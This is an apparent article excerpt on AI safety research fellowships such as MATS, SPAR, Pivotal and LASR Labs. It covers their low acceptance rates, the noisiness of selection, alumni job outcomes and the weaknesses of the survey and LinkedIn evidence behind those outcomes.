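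The bigger problem is getting in. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, including 13 on mentor-specific questions and three on a work test, without getting an offer. SPAR, a mentored research programme that took about 18% of applicants in that round, accepted yeedrag after an initial rejection that turned out to be a misunderstanding. Based on this experience, yeedrag recommends applying to about five SPAR projects, and not only to those with famous mentors.

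Selection is also quite noisy. In *MATS fellow selection*, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got into three cohorts, but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because most of the people admitted had scored well, so their scores varied little. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone would do badly, especially if they reached the later stages. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

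The programmes report good results for the people they admit. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS reports 75% for alumni from before 2026, slightly lower than the 80% it reported earlier for those who graduated before 2025. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of a course. Its courses take only 25 to 40 hours, so a lower figure is not surprising.

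Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. He calls the result directional because he judged quickly, and without a formal definition, who counted as working in AI safety. His sample also includes some current participants and leaves out people who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards, so one is not always enough. In a reply to a comment, he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

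In late 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey about what had helped them. Of these, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its analysis, MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three figures are added together. MATS also warns that the survey was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

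None of these figures shows how many fellows would have found safety jobs without the fellowship. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty will choose many people who were already likely to succeed. A better test would compare fellows with people who narrowly missed out, such as the 63 or so on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026.
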